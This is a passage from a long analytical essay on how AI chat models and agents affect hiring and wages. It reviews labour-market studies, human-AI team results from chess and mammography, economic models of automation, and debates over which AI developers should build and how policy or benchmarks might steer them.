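These figures are consistent with agents replacing some junior staff's work while experience and skill with AI remain in demand. But the changes for senior workers and AI users are small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that agents haven't replaced these workers, but they don't show that agents raise demand for them. Only 2.3 percent of postings expected the use of AI tools, and an employer can add that requirement to a posting without changing the job.

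The exposure measure may also be unreliable, because it relies on 26 weeks of stock prices. Companies one standard deviation more exposed were only 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, compared with an average likelihood of 5.5 percent. The decline in postings was largest in health care, at 6.7 percent, and was small and statistically insignificant in high technology and telecom. A coding agent would probably affect software companies before hospitals and drug makers, so stock prices may reflect something besides the use of agents.

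Companies can cut freelance work more easily than staff. Kharazian and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Stevens, which found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT later adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. Each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with about three cents more spending on AI. Firms may have dropped some projects or given them to employees, so this doesn't mean that three cents of AI did a dollar's worth of work. But the finding does show that AI could replace workers who aren't on the payroll, which a study of headcount would miss.

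### Comparing chat models with agents by date

None of these studies measures how developers trained the AI that a firm uses, but timing is a rough proxy. Developers trained the chat models that spread from late 2022 mainly through pretraining and human feedback, and added heavy reinforcement learning on tasks for the agents that spread from 2025. If the training objective matters for jobs, hiring should respond differently to agents than to chat models.

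| Suspected cause | Prediction for hiring | Prediction for pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human text | Falls from 2023, mainly for beginners whose knowledge comes from textbooks and manuals | The premium for formal knowledge shrinks, while experience keeps its value |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Changes little until 2025, then falls fastest in digital work that a computer can check | Falls for experts in checkable tasks and rises for people who direct agents and judge their work |
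| Rising capability and use, whatever the training | Falls as AI improves and spreads, in checkable and uncheckable work alike | Depends on which tasks AI takes over |

The timing of the payroll gap fits the first prediction better than the second. The gap for young workers grew by an average of 0.47 percentage points a month after ChatGPT's release, reaching 15 percent by July 2025, before most agentic use. It then grew more slowly, by 0.36 points a month, to 19 percent by June 2026, even though agents' share of the text that models processed on OpenRouter rose from about 8 percent to 64 percent over that second period.

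Other results also fit the first prediction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A model trained on text would have more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. But the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once the economists control for education, so it could instead reflect a bad job market for graduates.

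In job postings, by contrast, exposure to agents predicted lower growth after September 2025, while exposure to AI in general didn't. But Borri and colleagues measured how people used models, and the same model can answer a question or call a tool. They also found that growth in the agentic use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, was a weak predictor of hiring. DeepSeek and other developers of these models also use reinforcement learning on tasks, so the training method alone can't explain the result.

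A better test would measure which occupations lose jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates how feasible it is to train a model for each US occupation by reinforcement learning. An AI model scored 17,951 tasks on eight properties, such as whether someone can verify the result and whether a computer can simulate the setting. Tasks that need a body got zero. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored highest, at about 75 out of 100.

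Across all occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with the ratings in the payroll study, largely because physical work scores low on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out the physical tasks, the correlation dropped to 0.38. The two measures differ for editors, writers and physicists, for example, because chat models can speed up their work but it is hard to turn into a training environment. If reinforcement learning caused the decline in hiring, payroll clerks should have done worse than editors since 2025.

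Average scores on the index also vary with seniority, rising from 37.0 for entry-level positions to 42.9 for mid-level ones, then falling to 34.2 for executives. The payroll data don't match this pattern, because the gap there is largest for the youngest workers. In the postings data, jobs asking for at least two years of experience declined about as much as those asking for one year or less (3.5 and 3.3 percent), so the drop seems to have extended beyond entry-level jobs. That fits the index slightly better, but the payroll study counts employees while the postings study counts advertisements, and they measure exposure differently.

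No published study appears to have checked the index against hiring or pay. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink suggest comparing it with actual automation as a next step, and they stress that it doesn't forecast employment.

### Why the dates can mislead

Capability, price and adoption changed along with the training objective. By METR's time-horizon measure, the tasks that models can finish alone got much longer between early 2025 and late 2026. OpenRouter processed 6 trillion tokens in March 2025 and 483 trillion in September 2026. So even a clear break in hiring in 2025 could mean that AI had become capable and widely used enough to affect hiring, however it was trained. Some of the added capability comes from reinforcement learning itself, so the effects of capability and of the training objective overlap.

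Simultaneous product releases also make it harder to identify why hiring changed. Anthropic launched Claude Code 2.0 on the same day as a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that posted fewer jobs afterward could have been responding to the interface, the model or the publicity.

Interest rates are mainly a problem for the earlier date. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and the economists Iscenko and Curto Millet suggest that this explains much of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and the 18-point gap did not change. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software and finance. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

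Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, but leaving out technology firms reduced the payroll gap only slightly, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changed it. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring in data from online profiles and job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link to AI remained. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

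Employers can also react to AI before it can do the work. A firm that spends two years training a graduate has reason to hire fewer graduates if it expects an agent to do the job by the time the training ends. The decline that began in 2023 could therefore be a response to agents that didn't exist yet, and the comparison by date would wrongly attribute it to the chat models. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in combined roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. It adds that some layoffs officially attributed to AI seem to result from earlier overhiring or a wish to free up cash for AI investment. Borri and colleagues' exposure measure is especially hard to separate from expectations because expectations move stock prices.

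### Data that could separate the causes

The most useful data would cover similar firms that gave their staff chat assistants and agents at different times. Researchers would need monthly data on hiring, pay and freelance spending by occupation, and a record of which product and model each employee used. A firm that has to introduce agents gradually could choose at random which teams get them first, which would remove the problem that growing firms adopt AI first.

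Suppose two groups of firms already use the same chat assistant, and one group adds agents this year while the other adds them next year. Researchers could compare hiring of payroll clerks, whose work is easy to turn into an AI training environment, with hiring of editors, whose work isn't, in both groups.

| Change in hiring | Firms with agents | Firms still waiting | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
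| Payroll clerks | −12% | −5% | −7 points |
| Editors | −6% | −5% | −1 point |

The waiting firms show what would have happened anyway, including any effect of interest rates. The 1-point difference for editors shows the effect of agents on work that reinforcement learning doesn't cover. Subtracting it leaves a 6-point difference specific to trainable work. That difference would still not be a pure effect of the training objective, since payroll clerks and editors differ in other ways, but a general improvement in AI would not easily explain it.

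Researchers could get better evidence from cases where a vendor replaces the model inside a product but keeps the interface and price the same. If the new model had more reinforcement learning but about the same pretraining, any change in hiring would be easier to attribute to the added training. This would require developers to disclose what they changed and firms to keep the product long enough for hiring to respond.

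Demirer and colleagues already have part of this data in their usage records for all three generations of coding tools, but they measured code rather than jobs. Commits rose by 180 percent, while finished releases rose by only 30 percent. If employers hire according to how much finished software they can sell, employment would respond to the smaller increase, and a study would need many firms to detect the effect. Linking such usage records to payrolls would be the most direct way to find out whether agents affect hiring differently from earlier assistants.

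## Do people still add value as AI improves?

Employment data can only cover the AI that employers have used so far, and most of that AI still needed someone to direct or correct it. A system that makes a worker more valuable today could replace that worker once it can do the job alone, even if its training objective never changes.

### How reliable AI has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues expect that AI will replace experts in some cases but will more often be better at collaborating with them, because a tool that automates a task has to be nearly flawless, while one that assists an expert only has to improve the expert's work. A spreadsheet that made up values or a surgical robot that malfunctioned would be unacceptable, but a stethoscope is useful if it improves a doctor's diagnosis. Modern AI also learns from examples instead of following fixed rules, which makes it useful for advice on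 unusual cases but harder to trust unsupervised.

How close to flawless AI has to be depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose AI diagnoses an engine, and a mechanic's check costs $20 and catches 80 percent of its mistakes. If an uncaught mistake costs $2,000, checking pays when

error rate × 0.8 × $2,000 > $20

which means an error rate above 1.25 percent. At 10 percent, each check saves $160 on average. At 1 percent it saves $16, less than it costs. If a mistake costs $2 million, checking pays until the AI makes fewer than one mistake in 80,000 diagnoses.

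The argument explains well why employers keep people today, especially where mistakes are expensive. It may not hold later, because error rates can fall, and it is weaker for jobs such as writing product descriptions, where mistakes are less expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that the core tasks of teachers, health-care workers and craftspeople are poorly suited to full automation "at least at present."

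### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

| Person with AI, compared with | Average difference (g) |
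| --- | --- |
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than its better member alone. The gain in creation tasks, such as writing or making images, could be chance because it rests on only 34 results. The difference between creation and decision tasks, however, is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let AI fill in routine parts around a person's idea. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice.

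The last two rows matter most for the future. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI scored 73 percent, people scored 55 percent, and people with the AI scored 69 percent. The researchers used the same design to test bird identification. The AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them an explanation, made no significant difference on average.

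This pattern suggests that a partnership that works while the AI is weaker could stop working once the AI is stronger, as the information-overlap model also predicts. But the experiments compare different tasks, and none followed one task as the AI improved. The person also made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to show that doing so works better.

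The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a newer, more encouraging comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that combined clinicians and AI models were more accurate than clinicians or models alone, because clinicians and models made different errors that partly canceled out.

How long that advantage lasts depends on how good the models get. Suppose two doctors and a model vote on yes-or-no cases, each doctor is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both doctors are right in 49 percent of cases. They disagree in 42 percent, and the model's vote decides those cases.

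| Model's accuracy alone | Accuracy of the majority vote |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 86.8% |

The doctors' votes stop helping when the model's accuracy passes 84.5 percent, because that is how often two doctors are right when they agree. Beyond that point, no way of weighting the three votes beats following the model alone. Four doctors who all agree are right 96.7 percent of the time, so a larger group can still help when the model is more accurate, but the hospital then pays four people for a smaller improvement.

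### Human-computer chess teams

In chess, people could still improve on a program's play after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. In freestyle chess, entrants may use any software they like, and a person who plays with a program's help is called a centaur.

The results of eight large freestyle chess tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 favored centaurs (humans playing with computer help), according to Nickel (2014) in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program to examine the moves. Of the 100 performances that most often matched that program's choices, 85 came from freestyle tournaments and only 15 from computers playing alone. However, the freestyle entrants did slightly worse than the computers when judged by the size of their errors. Even at its best, then, the human contribution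 was small enough that whether it appeared depended on the measure used.

It is hard to say exactly when that contribution disappeared. In February 2010, Chow wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that it "keeps shrinking." Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) described a forum discussion in which some players thought people still added something with a day for each move, but no longer did in 90-minute games. A few months later, in a tournament played at about that speed, centaurs led programs by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds. But they only broke even with Cryptic, a private program running on powerful hardware (4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws), so their whole lead came from games against other programs.

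By 2017, centaurs (teams of a human and a computer) no longer led programs playing alone. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, posted by Ozymandias, a participant's own tally after 20 rounds gave a program called Zor a performance rating of 2600 and the three best centaurs between 2587 and 2589. The gap means almost nothing, and Zor had also faced some unusually weak opponents.

People kept adding value for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs. But strong events now regularly end without a win, Jon Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Edwards won the world championship with just two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. The person in a centaur team once chose which program to trust, but a program now does that too, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is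 now run by computers* (2024).

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern's conclusion that the centaur era "lasted barely a decade." The tournaments roughly support this, but none was a controlled test. Entrants used different hardware, and when nine games in ten are drawn, a small human contribution is almost impossible to detect. A person who always plays the program's move can't make the team worse, so the change was that overruling the program stopped helping. Nickel adds that centaurs lost time operating their software and sometimes entered the wrong move.

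Chess expertise lost its value before centaurs, teams of a person and a program, lost theirs. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and program-only tournaments. Once players had programs, their results were predicted by their skill at choosing, tuning and working with those programs, and no longer by their skill at ordinary chess. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related. A grandmaster could therefore lose to a weaker chess player who was better with computers, even while people as a group still added value.

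A commenter on avturchin's post objected that chess says little about other work because it has a limited set of moves and players can see the whole board. That is a good reason not to assume that people in law or nursing will stop adding value on the same schedule as in chess. Whether a weaker partner matters also depends on the rules. The chess engines trained to suit weaker partners needed to do so only because a coin toss gave those partners half the moves, a rule that freestyle chess didn't have and most employers don't have either.

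### Fewer readings, more cancers found

In breast cancer screening, AI has both helped radiologists and reduced the need for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University).

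Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, the detection rate was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so the rate of false alarms was no higher with AI.

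AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* cites earlier results from the same trial that showed 44 percent less reading work. For every 1,000 women, there were about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, so roughly 880 women had only one reader. The AI replaced most of the second readings and made the remaining ones more effective.

Lower costs are unlikely to restore the lost readings. Sweden invites women at fixed intervals and would have to screen 79 percent more of them to need as many readings as before. But radiologists are scarce there, and Gommers told AJMC that the time saved could go to other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times. A country with plenty of radiologists could respond by employing fewer. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it didn't measure how much the last remaining radiologist adds.

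### The last task in a job

A person can become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of a job, if the result depends on every task going well. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use it to study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. Output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, lays out the formula. If AI does k of n tasks at quality θ, and the worker splits h hours evenly over the others, then

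output = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

where a is the quality the worker achieves per hour spent on a task.

Suppose a worker without AI splits an eight-hour day evenly across four tasks, and each hour adds a = 0.5 to a task's quality. Each task reaches a quality of 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over three of the tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend all eight hours on the fourth, which raises both its quality and total output to 4. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it can raise workers' income even though AI does most of the job.

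If the AI then improves at all four tasks, the best way to use the worker with these numbers is to keep them on one task.

| AI's quality on each task | Output with the worker | Output of AI alone | Added by the worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 171.5 | 150 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker's contribution grows ninefold, then falls to zero once AI can do the last task as well as someone who spends all day on it. High pay is therefore a poor sign of job security in this model. Gans similarly argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes credible, the worker may be worth more to the firm, but the firm also has a better alternative. The example favors the worker by assuming that four times the hours makes a task four times as good, though a lawyer's eighth hour on a case strategy probably adds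 less than the first.

Employers also have the most to gain from automating the last task. In Imas's example, automating any task costs $10 million. If the worker still has 19 other tasks to do, the firm must keep paying them, but once it automates the last one, it saves the whole salary. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job has a few core tasks, than about management consultants, whose job has many.

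People may lose a task to AI even if they do it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a series of steps and finds that a firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI also does the steps around it. This can happen because handovers take time. Suppose a person can do a step in 10 minutes, while leaving it to AI means 15 minutes of corrections later. If handovers took no time, the person should do the step. But if the person needs 4 minutes to take over from the AI and 4 to hand the work back, the total is 18 minutes, and the firm does better to leave the step to AI. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighboring ones.

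The difficulty of passing work between AI and people can also keep people in work. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a Chinese customer service firm where AI handles routine questions well, but people are better at noticing what a customer isn't saying. A senior manager there said that splitting each conversation between them would take too much switching back and forth. This difficulty is a reason to give people the whole conversation when they are needed at many points, but to leave it all to AI when they are needed at only one.

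### If AI is better at everything

Even if AI were better at every task, people could still have work as long as computing was scarce. This follows from comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever gives up less by doing it. Suppose an hour of computing can check four invoices or do drug research worth $200. Each invoice the AI checks then costs $50 in lost research. A person who checks two invoices an hour can therefore earn up to $100 an hour, even though the AI is twice as fast, provided the invoices are worth checking at $50 each.

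By this argument, people will have something useful to do, but they won't necessarily be paid decently for it. If computing becomes so plentiful that another hour of it costs $2, the AI can check an invoice for 50 cents, and the person can earn at most $1 an hour.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies an economy in which machines improve as they collect data. If automation is eventually complete, people's share of tasks shrinks slowly, so some work remains for a long time. Yet wages stagnate in the long run while output grows explosively. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the productivity and displacement effects on wages eventually exactly cancel. The dependence between tasks that raises a worker's value in the O-ring model therefore doesn't guarantee rising wages across the economy.

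### Responsibility and human company

The law can require a person's involvement even when AI could do the work alone. An airline that automated its repairs, for example, might still need a certified mechanic to approve them. But if a repair used to take a mechanic five hours and an approval takes 15 minutes, one mechanic can now approve 20 repairs in those five hours. The rule does more to preserve the occupation than the number of jobs in it, and lawmakers can change it if AI's safety record becomes better than people's.

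Customers may also want a person for reasons unrelated to quality, as Go audiences do. Professional chess continues even though the program Stockfish has a rating nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, according to TechSpot. However, chess supports few full-time players. According to a summary by abvx, Imas expects spending to shift toward work of this kind as machines make other things cheap, including services in which customers value trust, status or human presence. A therapist or a nursery teacher is more likely to keep customers because of this preference than a payroll clerk whom customers never meet.

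*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models how a public demonstration of a machine can make human work less meaningful before anyone loses a job. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to make up for the lost meaning, which gives them another reason to buy the machine.

### What training for the team could change

A joint objective could shorten handovers, though it can't make computing scarce, decide who is legally responsible for a repair, or give customers a taste for human company. If training taught the AI to leave its work so that a person could pick it up in one minute and hand it back in another, the 10-minute step would take 12 minutes in all. The firm would then give the step back to the person, because 12 minutes is less than the 15 minutes of corrections. The tandem-trained models suggest that this kind of training is possible, since their partners could continue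 the models' reasoning with almost no loss.

Training might also help people judge when to trust the AI, which explanations and confidence scores have mostly failed to do. But it can't get more out of a person's advice than the person knows. If two doctors answer only yes or no and are each right 70 percent of the time, their answers can't improve the accuracy of a model that is right 90 percent of the time, however well it has been trained to use them.

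An AI trained to make its reasoning easy to check might cut the cost of having a mechanic check a diagnosis from $20 to $5. The airline would then keep paying for checks until the error rate fell to about 0.3 percent, rather than 1.25 percent. The mechanic would be useful for longer, but each check would take only a quarter of the time.

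## Who decides what AI is trained for, and can that change?

An airline can buy an AI whose reasoning is easy to check only if some developer has trained one. When developers choose training objectives, they consider what customers will pay for, what competitors are building and what other researchers admire. Some developers say they have no real choice.

### Is the choice a false one?

The founders of Mechanize, the startup that sells training environments, made this case in October 2025. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the choice between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them a "false choice". Their argument has four steps:

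1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and people tend to invent it soon after it becomes possible. Two men an ocean apart discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.
2. A society can do without a technology that has a good substitute, such as nuclear power, but not one that gives a large and quick advantage, such as nuclear weapons.
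3. AI that replaces workers gives that kind of advantage. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.
4. A company that refuses to build such AI therefore just leaves it to others, and a country that refuses to adopt it falls behind.

Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly augment people in the short run because its abilities are limited. They also accept that regulation can delay full automation, but they oppose delay because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and enormous abundance.

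The history of simultaneous invention is good evidence that somebody will find a general capability once it is within reach, but weaker evidence about what products people will make with it. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. But the computing power didn't determine what OpenAI would train the model to do after pretraining.

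Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI startup Workshop Labs, replied to Mechanize's argument in *Technocalvinism*, comparing it to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Mechanize lists inventions that the Aztecs and the Spanish made independently. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although they built long paved roads. One could answer that carts arrived eventually, but then no example could count against the argument, because a missing technology might always arrive later.

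Drago's main claim is that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors supported solar power for years while it was too expensive to compete, and it got cheaper as manufacturers made more of it. If each doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by 20 percent, a product that starts twice as expensive as its rival costs about the same after three doublings (0.8³ = 0.51), assuming the rival's cost doesn't change. Drago hopes that AI tools for individuals will improve this way, since they have more customers than automation software and developers can update them faster. The opportunity may not last, because people can buy such tools only while they earn wages.

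Comparing AI assistants to solar power has two weaknesses. Making solar panels doesn't make coal plants more efficient, but one language model can power both an assistant and an agent that works alone, so much of what a developer learns by selling the assistant would also improve the agent. Solar power and coal also produce the same electricity, so solar fits Mechanize's own exception for technologies with good substitutes, but an employer who wants to stop paying a salary won't see an assistant as a good substitute for an agent.

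Drago's argument about timing is stronger. If AI replaces accountants in 2045 instead of 2030, an accountant who is 50 today can retire first, and schools have 15 more years to stop training people for the job. Mechanize could be right about where the economy ends up and still be wrong that developers' choices make little difference.

The last step of the argument also assumes that competitors can't agree to hold back. They often can't, but people's ability to coordinate can change. Countries have kept nuclear weapons but cut the total number far below its Cold War peak.

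Both sides have a commercial interest in this debate. Drago notes that Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for software engineers, and argues that it wouldn't need them if the outcome were fixed. This is a little unfair, since Mechanize only says that others would do the work later if it didn't. Drago's company builds AI meant to keep people in the economy.

### Why the market may automate too much

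Acemoglu and colleagues think employers and developers have reasons to prefer automation even when other uses of AI would be worth more to society. If they are right, economists have a reason to object when developers train AI to replace workers.

One reason is that some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, often because the firm depends on their know-how. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose a firm's output is worth 100, and its workers earn 60 but could produce and earn only 40 elsewhere. The firm can get the same output from an AI system that costs 45.

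| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners' profit | 40 | 55 |
| Workers' earnings | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 95 |

The owners gain 15 by using 45 worth of equipment to replace labor that was worth only 40 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents. Managers in conflict with a union also have a reason to replace workers, because a tool that makes workers more essential strengthens the union.

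Developers respond to what these buyers want. The leading AI companies have also built their sales teams and skills around automation software, and startups that hope to sell to those companies, or be bought by them, copy their priorities. This is called path dependence, where earlier choices make it cheaper to continue in the same direction. A tool for electricians might take years to develop, while automation software is ready to sell today.

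Acemoglu and colleagues also blame a professional ideal. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), its long-term goal, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Researchers who share that goal will see a model that needs a person as unfinished. The ideal also affects investment, because investors may not want to fund five years of work on an assistant if they expect AGI to make it obsolete in two. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is far off, but the length of the tasks that models can finish alone has grown so fast that investors could have the same worry without sharing the ideal.

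The size of the problem is unknown. Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. They also expect the market to correct some of the problem, since a developer who finds a neglected and profitable use for AI has an incentive to sell it.

### Policies that could reach training

Most of the nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose would affect how employers use AI, but four could also change what developers train models to do.

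Governments can influence what AI is trained for by acting as customers. In 2023, US government insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion for health care, 43 percent of the national total, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. In 2009, Congress offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI. If it also required evidence that nurses make better decisions with an AI system than without it, developers would have a reason to train for that result.

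Research grants could fund work on these methods. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, much less than the leading companies spend. Industry also hired almost 70 percent of new US PhDs in AI in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. But the experiments with tandem training and assistance games used small models, so a grant could pay for many such experiments. In Britain, the intelligence agency GCHQ is setting up a center with universities in Greater Manchester to study how people and AI can work together (University of Manchester, *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*).

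Taxes affect whether firms choose workers or AI by changing the price of each. The US taxes a firm more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to do their work. If a worker costs 100 before tax and an AI system costs 110, a 25 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on software raise those costs to 125 and 115.50, so the firm buys the AI. At equal rates, it would keep the worker. Equal rates would make developers' automation products harder to sell, but they wouldn't dictate how developers train AI, and firms would still buy an AI system that cost less than the worker before tax.

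Rights over expertise would affect training most directly, because they would cover the training data. Acemoglu and colleagues object that firms record their best employees' work, train a model on it and then no longer need those employees. Something similar happened to the top customer support agents. If workers owned these records, they could charge for them or refuse to hand them over.

But such rights could backfire. By making recordings of people at work more expensive, they would give developers another reason to use reinforcement learning, in which a model can practice tasks alone and needs a grader but not necessarily any recordings. Experts could also use their rights to block tools that help beginners, such as the customer support tool. Acemoglu and colleagues worry about this kind of protection elsewhere in their paper, where they suggest loosening the licensing rules that stop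 nurses from doing work doctors used to do.

### Can anyone tell in advance which AI is pro-worker?

A government that wants to buy or fund pro-worker AI has to be able to tell which AI qualifies. Gans considers the term "pro-worker AI" incoherent and doubts that anyone can predict how a given technology will affect workers. One example from Acemoglu and colleagues is an AI tool that helps teachers give each student the right level of attention. They hope that schools would hire more teachers to work with it. Gans replies that the tool might equally let more people teach well, which would reduce the value of experienced teachers.

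AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from an American think tank that favors free markets, adds historical examples. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service, even though the machines had seemed likely to eliminate tellers. Satellite navigation helped create ride-hailing and delivery apps. AEI doubts that officials in Washington could have foreseen any of this.

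These examples are good evidence that prediction is hard, but they don't show that the unplanned results were good for the workers. Drivers' relative earnings, for example, fell as ride-hailing spread. AEI also expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually. In the task model, whether that happens depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace.

Gans would rather start with what the market gets wrong. Fossil fuels were a clear case because nobody paid for the pollution they caused. Gans finds no market failure as clear in the case for steering AI, and calls the nine policies a "laundry list".

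This criticism goes too far when applied to rents and taxes. In both examples above, a worker costs the firm more than the worker could produce elsewhere, so the firm automates when it shouldn't. The price of labor is wrong in the ordinary sense, although economists still have to measure by how much. The criticism works better against the arguments about path dependence and the AGI ideal, because every industry builds on what it already does, and it's hard to say how much less it should do so.

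The policies also differ in how much officials have to predict. Taxing labor and software equally corrects a price and lets firms find the best technology, so a government doesn't have to know whether a teaching tool will raise teachers' pay. With grants and public purchasing, officials have to choose between projects. They could choose better if they had test results on what people achieve with each system, but most AI tests don't include people.

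### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. An AI lab can test a new version of a model on a benchmark overnight and keep the changes that raise the score. The benchmark therefore influences training even if nobody uses its score as the reward. For example, a version that stops to ask a question will fail a test where nobody answers, so the lab may discard that version, regardless of which training objective led it to ask.

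Researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human score. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this steers AI toward replacing people. The tests rarely measure whether a model's explanations help someone find an error, whether it adapts to what a person already knows, or whether that person learns anything. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, in *Position*, compare benchmarks to natural selection. A trait that evolved for one purpose can later become vital for another, but ideas that don't raise today's scores may be abandoned before they become useful.

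Kulveit and colleagues think researchers can influence what AI is trained for through their choice of benchmarks. This partly answers Mechanize, since a research community can change its standards without a treaty or a ban. It is uncertain how much this would influence the largest companies. Position papers like these argue for a change without measuring its effect, and a lab whose customers want automation will train for it whatever benchmarks academics adopt.

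### Scoring the person and the AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Brynjolfsson is the economist who warned of the Turing Trap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains how such a test would work. The designers specify who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. They then describe each model i with a production function, like the ones economists use for firms:

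Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the team's performance, K is the number of tokens or amount of computing the model may use, and L is the person's time in minutes. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting L to zero gives the model's. Here are invented results for two models that look for 100 faults, with a person who finds 50 alone in half an hour:

| Faults found | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
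| Model alone | 80 | 60 |
| Person and model | 82 | 85 |
| Added by the model | 32 | 35 |
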